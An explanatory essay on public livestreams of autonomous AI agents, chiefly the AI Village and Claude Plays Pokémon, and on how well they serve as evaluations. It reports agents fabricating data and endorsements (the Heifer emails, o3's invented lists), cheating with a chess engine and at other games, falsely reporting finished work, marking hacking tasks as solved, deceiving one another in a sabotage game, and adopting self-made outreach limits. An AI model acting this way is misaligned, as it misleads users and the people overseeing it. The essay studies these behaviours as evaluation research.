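# Public livestreams of autonomous AI agents as an informal way to evaluate them

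## What a public agent stream is and how one works

A public agent stream is a broadcast in which anyone can watch an AI agent work, for hours or months. An agent is an AI model that runs in a loop, choosing an action, seeing the result and choosing again, with little or no human direction. Viewers usually see what the agent is working on, such as a game, a web browser or a conversation, and the text of its reasoning. Each stream has an operator, the person or organisation that sets it up, pays for the computing and can step in when something goes wrong.

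Some researchers treat these streams as evidence about what AI models can do and how they tend to behave, while others see them as entertainment with a sample size of one. Much of this disagreement depends on what text goes into the model, who can talk to it while it works, and how much of this an outsider can check afterwards.

### Three kinds of stream

In the simplest kind of stream, one agent plays one video game. Its precursor was Twitch Plays Pokémon, a channel on the streaming site Twitch that involved no AI. In 2014, thousands of viewers there jointly controlled a single game of *Pokémon Red* and finished it in 16 days. On Claude Plays Pokémon, which went live on 25 February 2025, the AI company Anthropic's model Claude played the same game alone while viewers watched and commented.

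That stream began as a private test. The Information reported in launch week that Anthropic employee David Hershey had wanted to see how Claude would manage a long project alone, and had tried successive versions on the game. Claude 3 Sonnet could not start the game, 3.5 Sonnet did slightly better, and 3.7 Sonnet got far enough that Anthropic opened the test to the public. BGR's *Claude AI Playing Pokemon Red Might Be Your Next Twitch Obsession* lists what the developer had built around the model: virtual buttons, a view of the screen, a place to keep notes, and a tool that reads facts directly from the game's memory in case Claude misjudges the picture. This kind of software is called a harness, or sometimes a scaffold. Every agent needs one to feed the model information, store its memory and carry out its actions.

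The second kind of stream features an AI VTuber. A VTuber is a streamer who appears as an animated character, and in an AI VTuber a model produces the speech. The best known, Neuro-sama, has been on Twitch since late 2022. Its show consists of talking with viewers, so much of what it responds to comes from them, whereas people watching Claude play Pokémon look on while it works. Neuro-sama's show also has no final goal, such as finishing a game.

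In an agent village, several agents share a chat room and pursue goals in the real world, each with its own computer and an internet connection. The main example is the AI Village, a project of AI Digest. AI Digest belongs to the nonprofit Sage, according to *AI Village*, a page from MATS, a training programme for AI safety researchers. Binksmith's *Introducing the AI Village* announced the project in April 2025, with four agents and one instruction, to raise as much money for charity as they could. The operators usually give the start date as 1 April, though they count 2 April as day one in their data.

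Because of these differences, each kind of stream could be evidence for different things. In a game, anyone can track progress by seeing which town the player has reached, but the player meets almost nobody. A VTuber meets people constantly but has no comparable measure of progress. Village goals fall between the two. When the agents raise money, the total is easy to add up, but they raise it on live websites, among other agents and sometimes strangers, and conditions differ every week.

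### One turn of the loop

The AI Village is a good example because its operators have described in some detail how it works. Binksmith explains in *How the AI Village works* (June 2026) that the agents run on the same models as ChatGPT, Gemini and Claude. These models take in text and images and output text, so they can't click on anything themselves. An agent can use a computer because a server passes messages between the model and the machine.

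A turn starts when the server assembles a prompt, which is all the text and images the model will receive. The prompt begins with the operators' description of the agent's situation, the tools it may use and the current goal. It then gives the agent's memory, which is the notes the agent has written for itself. It ends with new messages from the other agents and the agent's own latest actions, along with the thoughts that went with them.

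The model takes all this as input and replies in a fixed format that names one tool from a menu. The reply might specify a click at certain coordinates, text to type or a message to post to the group chat. The server carries out the request on the agent's computer, takes a screenshot and sends it to the model in a new prompt. Then the model picks another action. A task that a person would consider one step, such as filling in a web form, can take many of these turns, and a click that lands a few pixels off adds at least one more.

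The harness is nearly the same for every agent. Gemini models get two extra instructions because they kept making certain mistakes. One is to look up an element's position before clicking on it. DeepSeek-V3.2 cannot process images, so it works through typed commands and uses email through a script the operators wrote. It sometimes asks other agents to do jobs that need a mouse.

### How an agent remembers

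The model retains nothing between turns, so the agent can use earlier information only if it is in the current prompt. The prompt has a maximum size, called the context window, and a record of hours of clicking would fill it.

To compress an agent's history, the Village's server encourages the agent after every 40 actions to use a tool named "consolidate" to record everything worth keeping from the current session. The server adds this entry to the end of the existing memory, removes the rest of the session from the agent's view, and starts a new session. Once the memory passes a set length, the agent has to rewrite it in shorter form. The operators urge the agent to keep as much as it can, and they reject a rewrite that is absurdly short, because one careless summary could erase months of notes.

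Agents still lose information. Binksmith mentions agents that stop recording that they have a Twitter account and never tweet again. If an agent realises that something is missing, it can use a search tool to look for it. The tool sends the agent's question to a second AI, which reads the chat transcript for the relevant dates and writes an answer.

Forgetting may be a smaller problem for an agent than misplaced certainty. Kozobarich, who followed the Village as an outside observer, points out in *What To Expect When You’re Expecting (A World of Multi-Agent Systems)* that a summary tends to keep the conclusion and drop the doubt. An agent that wrote "I checked the document" after a hurried look will read those words a week later as settled fact, and so may any agent it tells. Within a session, it could look back through its recent actions and notice that the check was hurried. After a few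 rounds of compression, the prompt no longer contains anything to compare the note with.

The memory also persists when the goal changes. In the Village, an agent that gets a new goal on Monday still has its notes from every earlier goal, including mistaken beliefs about the website it used last month. Its weekly results are therefore not strictly separate trials. In Pokémon, by contrast, the operator can easily start a separate run (one continuous attempt at a task) by restarting the game with an empty notebook.

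### What people can change

An intervention is anything a human does during a run that alters its course, such as restarting a crashed program or giving a hint. The Village has changed its policy on interventions a lot. From April to August 2025, any viewer could write in the group chat. Some viewers helped agents that were stuck, some sent the agents on errands, and a few trolled them. Binksmith thinks the help was useful for that first generation of models, which could barely make progress alone. The operators then closed the chat to the public to see what the agents did unaided. Results from before and after the closure are hard to compare, regardless of which models were running.

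Under the rules Binksmith described in June 2026, the operators post a message to launch each goal and then perhaps one to four steering messages over the rest of the week. They write when they have to pause the Village for a repair, or when an agent is reasonably confused about something they forgot to explain. When the agents wander far from the goal, the operators sometimes send a message and sometimes let them continue to see where it leads. The messages appear in the group chat, where viewers can read them.

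With more than 15 agents running 20 hours a week, this came to only two to five human messages in over 300 agent-hours of work. The count alone is a poor guide to how independently the agents acted, because one message can redirect every agent in the room, and whether the operators send a correction depends on what they find interesting that week.

Humans also review some of what the agents send to the public. An agent that wants to contact a real person, or post on a site meant for people, must first submit the recipient and the text for approval. The operators introduced this rule after seeing agents overestimate how much strangers would value hearing from them, and they approve a request only if it offers the recipient substantial value. Replies to people who wrote first need no approval, and neither do messages to AI agents outside the Village. For researchers, cold outreach since the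 rule began therefore reflects human approval as well as the agents' own choices.

A few influences don't fit neatly under either heading. The agents read the web and receive email, so outsiders can still give them ideas, although Binksmith says they often ignore their inboxes. Kozobarich reports that the operators added an automatic nudge for idle agents. The nudge is part of the harness because no human sends it, but it changes what a viewer sees just as a typed reminder would.

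### What viewers see and what they don't

A visitor to the Village's website can watch the agents' screens and group chat live, or go back to any earlier moment. The site also has summaries of each goal and a profile of each agent. The profile of DeepSeek-V3.2 in AI Digest's *DeepSeek News Wire*, for instance, includes the agent's projects, an account of its career, a chart of how often it gives orders to other agents and the opening of its latest memory file. Claude Sonnet 5.5 wrote the account, which carries a notice that it might contain inaccuracies.

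The log is the fuller record, storing what an agent saw, reasoned and did. Researchers can apply for AI Digest's *AI Village dataset*, which holds about 1.14 million turns of computer use with screenshots, 123,000 chat messages and the memories that agents wrote for themselves. AI Digest reviews each application by hand and forbids using the data to train AI systems without written permission.

AI Digest cautions that agents, especially older ones, misread their screens and misreport what happened, so researchers should check agents' accounts against the screenshots. DeepSeek-V3.2, for example, reported posting seven technical comments on the code-sharing site GitHub, but another agent checked and found none. A viewer who read only the chat would have believed the report. The daily summaries can contain the same kind of error because the models that write them do not see inside the computer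 sessions.

Even researchers cannot see the whole setup. The dataset leaves out the exact prompts, which AI Digest may release separately to people it has vetted, and the harness code is not public. AI Digest instead keeps a dated list of changes to prompts, tools, memory and the set of agents, and asks researchers to read it before drawing conclusions about behaviour over time. This is sound advice because if agents grow more cooperative from one month to the next, the cause could be a better model or a reworded instruction, and the chat would look the same either way.

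### Size, hours and cost

The Village has grown quickly, so any figure for its size needs a date. AI Digest's timeline records when agents joined and left during 2025, so readers can work out the early numbers from it.

| Date | Agents | Hours each weekday | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| April 2025 | 4 | 2 | Kozobarich |
| 18 July 2025 | 4 | 3 | AI Digest |
| 22 October 2025 | 8 | 4 | AI Digest |
| June 2026 | more than 15 | 4 | Binksmith |
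| Summer 2026 | 27 | 8 | Kozobarich |
| 22 November 2026 | about 48 | not stated | AI Digest |

The last count is inferred from AI Digest's November roster, which has 62 names, the final 14 of which appear to be agents that have left. The roster also doesn't sort agents by village, and there are now two villages. At the end of August 2026, the operators were running 27 agents in the main Village and 11 in a side village that is open to humans. The longer day began by late July, when the AI Village newsletter listed the hours as 9am to 5pm Pacific time. DeepSeek-V3.2's profile shows a memory entry from 4:38 on a Friday afternoon in November, which fits that schedule.

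The Village grew this much because its operators changed their policy on replacing agents. In the first month, they replaced three of the original four as newer models came out. Now they add each new frontier model from a leading provider and seldom retire the old ones, because they want to see what kind of culture forms over a long period. By June 2026 they usually split the agents between two chat rooms, one for the most capable model from each leading developer plus the best open-source model, and one for the rest.

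Binksmith put the cost of computing and infrastructure at around $10,000 a month in June 2026. At 20 hours a week and a little over 15 agents, that is somewhat less than $8 for each hour that one agent runs. The newsletter repeated the monthly figure in July next to the new eight-hour day, but other passages in the same text still referred to the old four-hour day, so the figure most likely predates the change and the current cost is probably higher. Kokotajlo's *My pitch for the AI Village* (2025) estimated, when the Village was much smaller, that running it around the clock would cost $400,000 a year.

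### How a laboratory benchmark differs

The usual way to compare AI models is a benchmark, a fixed set of tasks with automatic scoring. In a typical coding benchmark, the agent gets a program with a known fault in each task and submits a repair, which passes or fails when a script runs the program's tests. Every model gets the same tasks from the same starting state, with no notes from earlier runs. The score is the share of tasks passed.

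The number of tasks matters because models are partly random, and the same model can pass a task on one attempt and fail it on the next. If a model passes a share *p* of *n* independent tasks, the standard error of its score is √(*p*(1 − *p*)/*n*). For a model that passes 60% of 100 tasks, this is about 4.9 percentage points, so a rival's three-point lead could easily be luck. With 1,000 tasks, the standard error falls to about 1.5 points. The formula applies only when tasks are separate and each attempt starts afresh. The Village meets neither condition, because its goal changes most weeks and its agents remember the old ones. Kozobarich describes it as closer to a field site than to a controlled experiment, which seems right.

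Construct validity is the degree to which a test measures the ability it is said to measure, and even a precise score can lack it. Doubts of this kind drew Anthropic's staff to Pokémon. Dianne Na Penn, who led research for the company's product team, told The Information that multiple-choice questions cannot show how well a model pursues a goal, just as an SAT score does not settle how clever someone is. Her criticism applies less to benchmarks that already make a model act in a loop. Streams have the same problem. In the first days of Claude Plays Pokémon, BGR noticed that Claude sometimes failed to recognise a door. A player that cannot find the door will progress slowly however well it plans, so anyone who uses its progress to measure planning is partly measuring its vision.

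Both methods also depend on elicitation, the effort to draw out a model's best performance. A weak result may mean that the model lacks the ability or that its harness limited it. The Village's operators explored this by adding a second copy of Claude Opus 4.5 that ran in a harness based on Claude Code, Anthropic's programming tool. Over four months they noticed no major difference in competence between the two copies. They were judging one model by observation, without scores, and the copies worked in the same Village and could have learned from each other. The comparison is decent evidence that the standard harness wasn't severely limiting Opus 4.5, but it can't rule out a moderate handicap, or a large one for some other model.

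Binksmith acknowledges that a harness designed for one domain, such as Pokémon, would get better results there. The Village uses a general harness partly so that the agents can attempt almost any goal, and partly because a specialised one makes it hard to separate the model's contribution from a clever programmer's.

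## The view that streams show what laboratory tests miss

In a benchmark, someone chooses the problem, gathers the information and decides what counts as success before the model starts. People who value streams as evidence think this leaves out much of what an agent has to do in ordinary use. In the interview *Shoshannah Tekofsky on how AI agents suck at personality tests*, Tekofsky, who works on the AI Village, gave the example of a goal her team set in October 2025: reduce global poverty as much as possible. Before they could start, the agents had to work out what that meant and what they were capable of. She said that many people who ask an AI model for help define the task just as loosely, and that a model can be very good at solving well-defined problems without being good at defining them. Binksmith made a similar point in mid-2025 on *The AI Village*, an episode of the podcast *The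 Cognitive Revolution*. He called the Village a "very messy eval", but one in which the agents do all the strategising, including choosing a fundraising website.

In Engadget's *Claude isn’t a great Pokémon player, and that’s okay*, David Hershey said he cared more about how Claude works "over a very long period of time" than about whether it follows instructions, which he already knew it did well. He could have programmed a route through the game, but that would have tested instruction-following instead.

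Daniel Kokotajlo, lead author of the forecast *AI 2027*, gave the Village $100,000 in 2025. According to The Cognitive Revolution, he described it as a qualitative benchmark. He compared it to a row of pictures that successive versions of the image generator Midjourney made from the same prompt. Anyone can see the improvement at a glance, and they would learn much less from a table of scores.

Together, supporters of this view make four claims: streams run long enough for slow failures to appear, reveal behaviour nobody thought to test for, show how agents affect one another, and show progress between generations of models. Most of the evidence comes from the AI Village's first nine months. In *What did we learn from the AI Village in 2025?*, Tekofsky counts 16 goals and 19 models between April and December, with 20 to 80 hours for each goal. She offers the results as existence proofs, meaning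 single cases that show something can happen but not how often. Such cases are most useful when a laboratory would have struggled to produce them.

### Failures that take weeks to develop

Gemini 2.5 Pro joined the Village in April 2025. In late June the operators asked the agents to open competing online shops, and Gemini spent most of two weeks unable to list a product because its clicks kept missing the buttons. It mistook its own errors for faults in the system and recorded them that way in its memory, so when later clicks missed, it already had an explanation in its notes. Eventually it published "A Desperate Message from a Trapped AI: My Plea for Help". The operators fixed its computer and talked with it until, as they put it, it felt better.

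A short test of computer use would have caught the misclicking but probably missed the belief, because benchmark tasks normally start with an empty memory and Gemini's explanation grew out of notes it had written itself. Now that someone has seen the belief, researchers could study it in a laboratory by giving some fresh copies of the model a memory full of reports about broken buttons, giving others a clean memory, and comparing what they do when a click fails. Tekofsky asks whether a fresh Gemini would end up the same way, but the Village has only one copy, so watching it can't settle the question. She said in her interview that other people had run into similar gloom in Gemini 2.5, which is some reason to think the tendency belongs to the model.

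The same agent developed a more elaborate version in 2026. *Saving Gemini*, from July, describes a "Hostile Environment Manifesto" in which Gemini logged what it took as proof that an intelligent adversary was working through its computer. Gemini had by then run for over 1,427 hours. On 22 June the operators asked the other agents to help. Several told Gemini that it might be wrong, and Claude Sonnet 4.6 told it that there was no adversary. Gemini proposed dismantling its own firewall, and two GPT agents urged it not to. After nine minutes of this exchange, Gemini left the firewall alone, tried its tools again and concluded that everything worked.

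The operators then checked whether the change lasted, which a one-day test could not have shown. A week later, the correction was still in Gemini's memory, and Gemini had started accepting the Village's goals again, after its false belief had stopped it from trying. It was no better at achieving them, though. It now attributed its failures to bugs, while the operators still saw mostly misclicks.

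Claude's slow failures in Pokémon also involved wrong assumptions. Hershey told Engadget that Claude 3.7 Sonnet would act on a guess for hours, whereas earlier models would have done so more or less forever. On its third run, it got lost in Mt. Moon, a cave early in the game, and deliberately let all its Pokémon faint so that the game would return it to a nearby town. It then deleted its notes on the cave because it wrongly believed it had reached the other side. *Open-World Evaluations for Measuring Frontier AI Capabilities* (2026), which compares long, messy tasks of this kind, reports that Claude was stuck in Mt. Moon for about 80 hours.

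An hour-long test would have ended long before any of this happened. But finding slow failures depends on the length of the run and doesn't require an audience. Hershey had been working on the project privately since around June 2024, about eight months before the public could watch, and any company can leave a model running on a game for as long as it likes. Broadcasting the run has the separate benefit of letting people outside the company see the failures too.

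Another slow problem is that agents can't easily tell when they have finished. Kozobarich describes Claude Sonnet 4.5 having a run of short, broken sessions, promising each time to make progress, and then quitting 80 minutes early. Agents also keep producing records long after they stop being useful. They write onboarding guides they don't point newcomers to, and they rediscover lessons they already wrote down. By August 2026 Claude Opus 4.6 had built a "memory palace" of 44,363 rooms to document the Village's history, but according to *AI Village Reacts to HuggingFace Incident*, many of the memories are distorted or missing.

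A controlled study reached much the same result. TerraLingua, which Kozobarich summarises, put agents in a simulated world where they could leave written artifacts for their successors. The artifacts stabilised the group's knowledge only when later agents read and reworked them. Agents encouraged to be more creative produced more artifacts and neglected basic tasks such as gathering resources. Laboratory tests can therefore find failures of this type if the simulated world lasts long enough for agents to inherit earlier work.

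### Behaviour nobody had planned to test

In September 2025 the operators asked the agents to design, run and write up an experiment on human subjects. The agents decided to study how an AI's personality affects people's trust in it. Their first design, as Tekofsky recalled in her interview, had 120 conditions and assumed they had research staff, money to pay participants and an ethics board. They had none of these, and the operators stepped in to stop them from unintentionally misleading participants about payment and ethics approval. After two weeks they had 39 of the 126 responses they needed. According to the machine-written summary on AI Digest's timeline, they then discovered that they had never put the experimental conditions into the survey. Without a control group or any conditions to compare, the responses couldn't show how personality affects trust.

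A written exam on experimental design might well have missed this error, because the agents' plan included the part that made the project an experiment, but their survey form did not. A laboratory could catch the error by giving an agent a similar project over many sessions, with simulated respondents, and checking the finished survey against the plan. That test would be fairly ordinary to build, but someone would first have to suspect that an agent might make such an omission.

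The agents' December 2025 chess tournament is weaker support for streams. Tekofsky reports that the only checkmates came from agents using Stockfish, a free chess program far stronger than any human player, instead of choosing their own moves. DeepSeek-V3.2 won the tournament this way. A laboratory could easily find such behaviour by leaving a chess engine within reach and comparing the agent's moves with the engine's, and it could repeat the games with many copies of each model. The Village did give different models the same opportunity to cheat, and only the Claude agents refused it, according to *AI Village Reacts to HuggingFace Incident*. The same post says that GPT-5.5 cheated at the word game Wordle in 2026 and that o3 cheated on a personality test in 2025.

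The Claude agents' good behaviour is only limited evidence of honesty, because an agent that won't use a chess engine may still report work it hasn't done. The operators say they have not caught the Claude agents cheating, but Tekofsky also found that these agents exaggerate what they have achieved. Claude Opus 4, for instance, claimed to have completed over 50 tests in a benchmark the agents had designed, but had done only a fraction of them. Prepared tests can also easily detect false claims of completion. A commenter on Redwood Research's blog mentions Village agents that "solved" a hacking exercise by marking its tasks as completed, which an automatic check of the tasks themselves would have exposed.

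The best evidence that streams lead to unplanned discoveries is behaviour so odd that nobody would have thought to test for it. When its computer responded slowly during a chess game, Gemini 3 Pro concluded that a tired human was pressing the buttons, used the Village's tool for requesting a human helper, and asked that person to have a cup of coffee. Another time, when the operators asked for an empty inbox, it archived every email at once. In the summer of 2026, some agents based on GPT-5.6 began to follow stricter limits on contacting others than the operators had set. One of them, Luna, filled its memory with rules against bothering anyone, even though its assigned goal was outreach to other AI agents. Luna would probably have scored well on a standard test of whether agents obey restrictions.

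Observation is most useful when it leads to a proper test, as it did with o3. Viewers often thought o3 was lying. In a side village, Tekofsky's team gave several models a fresh memory and asked each to open a Twitter account. The Claude agents refused or gave up. o3 couldn't open an account either, but it made up a username and password and proposed to report them. The team then searched the Village's records and found that o3 often invented placeholder data when it couldn't find the real thing, forgot that it had done so, and later treated the data as true. Tekofsky says in *What Do We Tell the Humans?* that no other agent had this habit.

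The side-village test was a small laboratory experiment, and it revealed the invention in a single request. The forgetting took longer because it happened as o3 compressed its memory over many sessions. Tekofsky sees her observations of models' personalities mainly as a source of hypotheses, and o3 is a good example of how well that can work.

Watching a stream reveals a behavior only if somebody notices it. Binksmith acknowledges that the agents now do far more than the operators can look into. The blog reports what caught someone's attention, so a dull but important habit could go unnoticed for months.

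### Searching the reasoning for intent to deceive

The Village's clearest case of a claim gradually becoming false involved the charity Heifer International. During the poverty goal, Claude Opus 4.1 built a web tool that checks whether someone qualifies for benefits, and the Claude agents offered it to charities by email. Two Heifer representatives separately wrote back and politely declined. According to Tekofsky, Claude Sonnet 4.5 reasoned that the refusal showed Heifer had read and reviewed the tool. It told the other agents that Heifer had declined, but also that Heifer had "validated" the tool and that this was social proof. The agents then exaggerated the claim as they repeated it to other charities. They said that Heifer found the tool valuable, then that Heifer had tested its loading speed (o3 had run that test), and eventually that Heifer was deploying it globally. By the end, Kozobarich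 reports, agents were writing that Heifer used it to check the eligibility of more than 100 million people.

Opus 4.1 had received one of the refusals itself and understood it correctly at the time. Its memory contained both the refusal and Sonnet's claim of validation, but it still made the false claim. Tekofsky found no statement in the Claude agents' reasoning that they meant to lie or exaggerate. When she published this in November 2025, she wrote that the team had run 16 models without noticing a "smoking gun", meaning an agent that states in its reasoning that it intends to lie, and then lies.

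These false claims prompted the team to search systematically for signs of intentional deception in 109,000 summaries of agents' reasoning. Tekofsky reported in February 2026 that they had found 64 cases in which an agent expressed an intent to fabricate information and then did so. The fabrications included fake web addresses and reports of actions the agents had never taken. She doesn't explain whether people or a model read the summaries, or how the team settled borderline cases.

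The rate is 64 cases in 109,000 summaries, or about 6 in 10,000. Cases this rare are a good reason for long runs. If each summary independently had the same chance *p* of containing a case, the chance of seeing at least one in *n* summaries would be 1 − (1 − *p*)ⁿ. With *p* at 0.00059, a test that produced 1,000 summaries would have about a 44% chance of including a case, and reaching 95% would take around 5,100 summaries. Real cases probably cluster in particular agents and goals, so these figures are only rough estimates.

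The count is best read as a minimum for deception as a whole. It leaves out every falsehood for which the agent stated no intention, including the Heifer emails and o3's forgotten placeholders. It also depends on summaries, which can omit things. In *The Drama and Dysfunction of Gemini 2.5 and 3 Pro*, Kozobarich and Horwitz noticed that the displayed reasoning of both Gemini agents suddenly became breezy, and suspected that a smaller model was rewriting it. If so, the rewrite might omit an intention that was in the original reasoning. It could also add one that wasn't there, so a few of the 64 may be spurious, but the omissions seem likely to matter more.

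The denominator also makes the behaviour look rarer than it is. Many of the 109,000 summaries must concern clicks and scrolling, which give an agent nothing to fabricate. The share of reports that an agent knowingly invented would be a more useful figure, and it is surely higher than 6 in 10,000.

A laboratory could do this search at least as well. An AI company can read its models' full reasoning and can set tasks in which the honest answer is "I couldn't find it", so that cases come up more often. Even without access to the reasoning, researchers can find false reports quickly. In *Agents of Chaos*, twenty researchers interacted with a group of agents for two weeks, sometimes as attackers, and several agents said they had finished tasks when the state of the computer showed otherwise. In the Village, months of live viewing had turned up no stated intent to lie, but a search of the stored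 summaries found 64 cases, some of which may date from after November.

### How agents affect one another

The invented contact list is the best-known example of one agent's error spreading to the others. In May 2025 the Village's four agents set out to write a story and celebrate it with 100 people in person. They spent about 14 days looking for a venue, with a nonexistent $2,000 budget, before Binksmith suggested a park. Then o3 announced that it had a list of 93 people to invite. According to AI Digest's *Season 2 Recap*, o3 told Claude Sonnet 3.7 to look up the list, and Sonnet took this as an instruction to make a file. It created an empty one with "Mailing-List-Export-93" in its name. The file seemed to confirm that the list existed, and all four agents spent four days trying to recover its contents, even though several humans repeatedly told them there had never been a list.

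The Village ran for two hours a day at the time, so the search took each agent eight hours or more. AI Digest's *Write a story and celebrate it with 100 people in person* (2025) gives 48 hours for the whole goal, so about a sixth of that time went on the list. The event took place, with 23 people attending and a human volunteer running it.

A test of o3 alone could have shown that it invents resources, which AI Digest later discovered, but not that Sonnet would create the empty file or that the other agents would treat their shared search as a reason to keep searching. Kozobarich describes another occasion when agents searched for a document that didn't exist, used their logs of the search as evidence that it did, and took the humans' correction for gaslighting. Claude Opus 4.5 later wrote a history that presents the episode in a somewhat proud tone, as the time the agents trusted their collective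 experience over official pronouncements.

Gemini 2.5 Pro's mistakes spread in a similar way. It once led the other agents through a week of debugging in which they documented 26 supposed bugs. Kozobarich and Horwitz watched the Claude agents, usually the steadiest in the Village, begin to doubt their own computers and give up on tasks they could have done. Doubt can mislead an agent as badly as trust. *The Best Lack All Conviction*, an outside observer's log of one day in November 2025, describes a Claude Opus agent that had replied to a comment on its blog. Another agent couldn't find the comment, so Opus checked, misread the website's reply form, and declared its own reply a "confirmed hallucination".

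Tekofsky's *Can Agents Fool Each Other?* describes a sabotage game that the operators gave twelve agents in March 2026. The agents were building a video game together, and each secretly rolled a die every morning. Any agent that rolled a one had to sneak a reference to an egg into the video game that day without getting caught, and the others could vote out a suspect. DeepSeek-V3.2 became suspicious of GPT-5, which had been quiet because of technical problems, and claimed to find the letters "EGG" encoded in the blank spaces of its code. Every other agent voted with DeepSeek. GPT-5 apologised, although it had never been a saboteur.

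Kozobarich also describes a stranger episode from the same game. Claude Sonnet 4.5 admitted in the public chat that it was a saboteur, then denied having said so. Another agent produced the message with its timestamp. Sonnet insisted that the others were confusing its private memory with the chat, and some of them couldn't find the message. The agent that had first spotted it apologised for spreading unverified information, even though the agents had the correct record in front of them.

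Only Claude Opus 4.6 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 got an egg past the others, each on a second attempt. The other agents were scanning new code for words connected with eggs, so Opus drew one as a shape. Claude Sonnet 4.6 refused to sabotage when it first rolled a one, saying that detection would stop it from working on the game, but agreed when it got another chance. These results are weak evidence of which models deceive best, because Gemini 3.1 and GPT-5.2 never rolled a one. A laboratory could compare the models much better by running the game several hundred times and giving each model equal turns as saboteur. But it would be less likely to discover the refusal if it assigned roles and discarded games in which a player declined.

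Laboratory studies of how false beliefs spread already exist. In the Mandela effect experiment that Kozobarich describes, researchers put agents into group discussions where other agents offered persuasive but false evidence about checkable facts, and the agents later reported the falsehoods as memories. *Agents of Chaos* also found that unsafe practices passed from one agent to another. *Emergence World* (2026) comes closer to the Village's conditions, with long runs in a simulated town where agents keep diaries, vote at the town hall and can punch each other.

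Such studies can measure how readily a planted falsehood spreads, which the Village can't. But in the Village, o3 produced the false contact list itself while trying to do its job, so viewers could see how the error arose as well as its consequences. This advantage will shrink as laboratories build test environments that run longer and are less scripted.

Agents can also inflate one another's plans. In August 2025 the Village's operators offered the agents a way to have humans do tasks in the physical world. One agent proposed an artwork visible from satellites, and another reduced this to a scavenger hunt. Within five minutes, while praising one another, the agents had added buried time capsules, environmental sensors and activities across 24 time zones. Kozobarich reports a similar result from an experiment by the political scientist Andy Hall, who asked agents to write a constitution to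 guide their policy recommendations. It grew from 200 words to nearly 10,000, and the agents spent more time debating procedure than making policy.

Agents sometimes perform better in a group. When the agents competed in August 2025 to complete as many games as possible, they told each other which games they had beaten, and those that copied these choices scored higher than they would have alone. AI Digest found this by rerunning the goal without a shared chat, where each agent stuck with whatever game it had landed on first. Tekofsky reports that in a few other comparisons, a single agent did about as well on a Village goal as the whole group. If that holds up, the confusion the extra agents cause roughly cancels out their contribution. In both cases, the question came from watching a stream, and answering it took a comparison with a separate run.

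### Progress from one model to the next

Hershey's tests of successive Claude models on Pokémon made progress easy to see. Early on, people at Anthropic treated it as an event when Claude left the hero's house and found Professor Oak, which takes a child a few minutes. Hershey told Engadget that with Claude 3.7 Sonnet, "you could squint and see signs of life". Someone who knows the game can appreciate that difference without training in statistics.

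The Village's operators saw a similar change within 2025. Tekofsky writes that o3 regularly abandoned its goals to work on spreadsheets and made up resources such as a phone, whereas GPT-5.2 had done neither. AI Digest's *The Persona-lities of the AI Village* reports that one of o3's spreadsheets reached 856 rows. Gemini 2.5 Pro expressed despair and gave up, while Gemini 3 Pro kept working through setbacks. Late-2025 agents generally told the truth more often and stayed on task longer, although they often became less effective once they had done the most obvious things.

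Her firmest figures come from comparing Claude Opus 4.5 with Claude Sonnet 3.7, a much older model that was still in the Village. Opus played 15 matches in the chess tournament and Sonnet played 8. When the agents built a museum of their year, Opus made 18 exhibits and Sonnet 8. The two worked on the same goals at the same time with nearly the same harness, so changes to the Village over the year can't explain the gap. But there was only one copy of each model, and the number of matches doesn't measure how well either model played.

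The other comparisons are less secure, partly because the failures that streams are supposed to catch develop slowly. GPT-5.2 came after GPT-5.1, which arrived in mid-November 2025, so its clean record covered less than three months when Tekofsky published. Gemini 2.5 Pro had been in the Village for about two months when its troubles with the shop began. Observers of the same stream can also disagree about a new model. Tekofsky wrote on 2 February 2026 that Gemini 3 Pro showed no distress. Eleven days later, Kozobarich and Horwitz described the same agent on the Village blog as paranoid in its own way, treating the Village as an adversary and its inbox as a war of attrition. The agent may well have been both persistent and paranoid, but the two accounts give rather different pictures of how far Google's models had come.

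The outcomes that the public finds easiest to understand, such as attendance and donations, are a poor guide to progress. An event the agents held in June 2025 drew 23 people. One they held a year later, with far more capable models, drew 15, according to AI Digest's *Village Echoes*. In May 2026 the AI Village blog titled its account of a fundraiser *More capable AI, less money raised*. Attendance and donations depend on how many people are curious about AI agents that month, and the 2025 agents had help from humans in the chat.

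Benchmarks are better than streams for measuring how much models have improved, because their tasks are fixed. Kokotajlo wants the Village to show what the improvement consists of. A newcomer can't learn from a higher score that last year's agent spent weeks on a spreadsheet nobody had asked for and this year's agent does the work. But a stream with a fixed task can stop being informative in the same way as a benchmark. Hershey told Engadget that Claude might pick up a tiny set of skills and beat the game, and after that he would learn little more from Pokémon about the next model.

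## The view that streams are too uncontrolled to measure anything

Claude Opus 4.5 made 18 exhibits for the Village's museum, but nobody knows whether a second copy would also have made 18, or only 9. Sceptics argue that such numbers are not measurements, because a measurement needs an estimate of how much the result would change if someone repeated the run.

People who run such tests concede most of this. In *Open-World Evaluations for Measuring Frontier AI Capabilities*, Sayash Kapoor and 17 colleagues, including Tekofsky, argue for giving agents long, realistic tasks and reading the logs closely. They accept that these tests are not standardized, that nobody can cleanly reproduce them, and that two runs of the same agent can differ more than runs of two different agents. In her review of 2025, Tekofsky warns that another run of the Village might have produced entirely different outcomes.

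### No control group and no second chance

In the Village, unlike in a controlled experiment, several things change at once. In late 2025 the operators discovered that Claude agents had tried to send about 300 emails, most of them containing invented claims like the ones about Heifer. Only dozens arrived, because the other addresses didn't exist. The operators later told the agents not to send unsolicited messages, but without a comparison group nobody can tell how much of any later fall in spam is due to that instruction. The operators also retire agents that derail the others, as they eventually did with o3, so the Village can become calmer without any model improving.

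Conditions outside the stream also change. AI Village's *More capable AI, less money raised* (2026) compares the agents' first charity fundraiser, which brought in about $2,000 in 2025, with a second that raised $510 a year later. The operators think the drop reflects fading curiosity about AI agents, but they can't confirm this by repeating the first fundraiser, because it would no longer be new. Kapoor and colleagues add that the web keeps growing, so an agent that attempts an old task today may find information that earlier agents didn't have.

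It is also unclear what counts as doing well. The 2026 agents raised about a quarter as much money, but they made several websites, a promotional video and a quiz, and the operators consider them obviously more capable. The operators are probably right, but they had to disregard the amount raised, even though raising money was the goal. Choosing the measure afterwards makes it easy to find a difference. If a viewer compares two equally good agents on 20 unrelated measures, and each measure has a 5% chance of showing a convincing gap by luck, the chance of at least one such gap is 1 − 0.95²⁰, or about 64%.

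### What one run can establish

An agent's true success rate is the share of attempts it would complete over a very large number of fresh runs. Statisticians usually rule out any rate that would give the observed result, or a better one, less than 5% of the time. By this standard, one success in one run rules out only rates below 5%, because an agent that succeeds 5% of the time has a 5% chance of succeeding in a single run. Three successes in three runs rule out rates below 37%. It takes 59 successes in a row to show that an agent succeeds at least 95% of the time.

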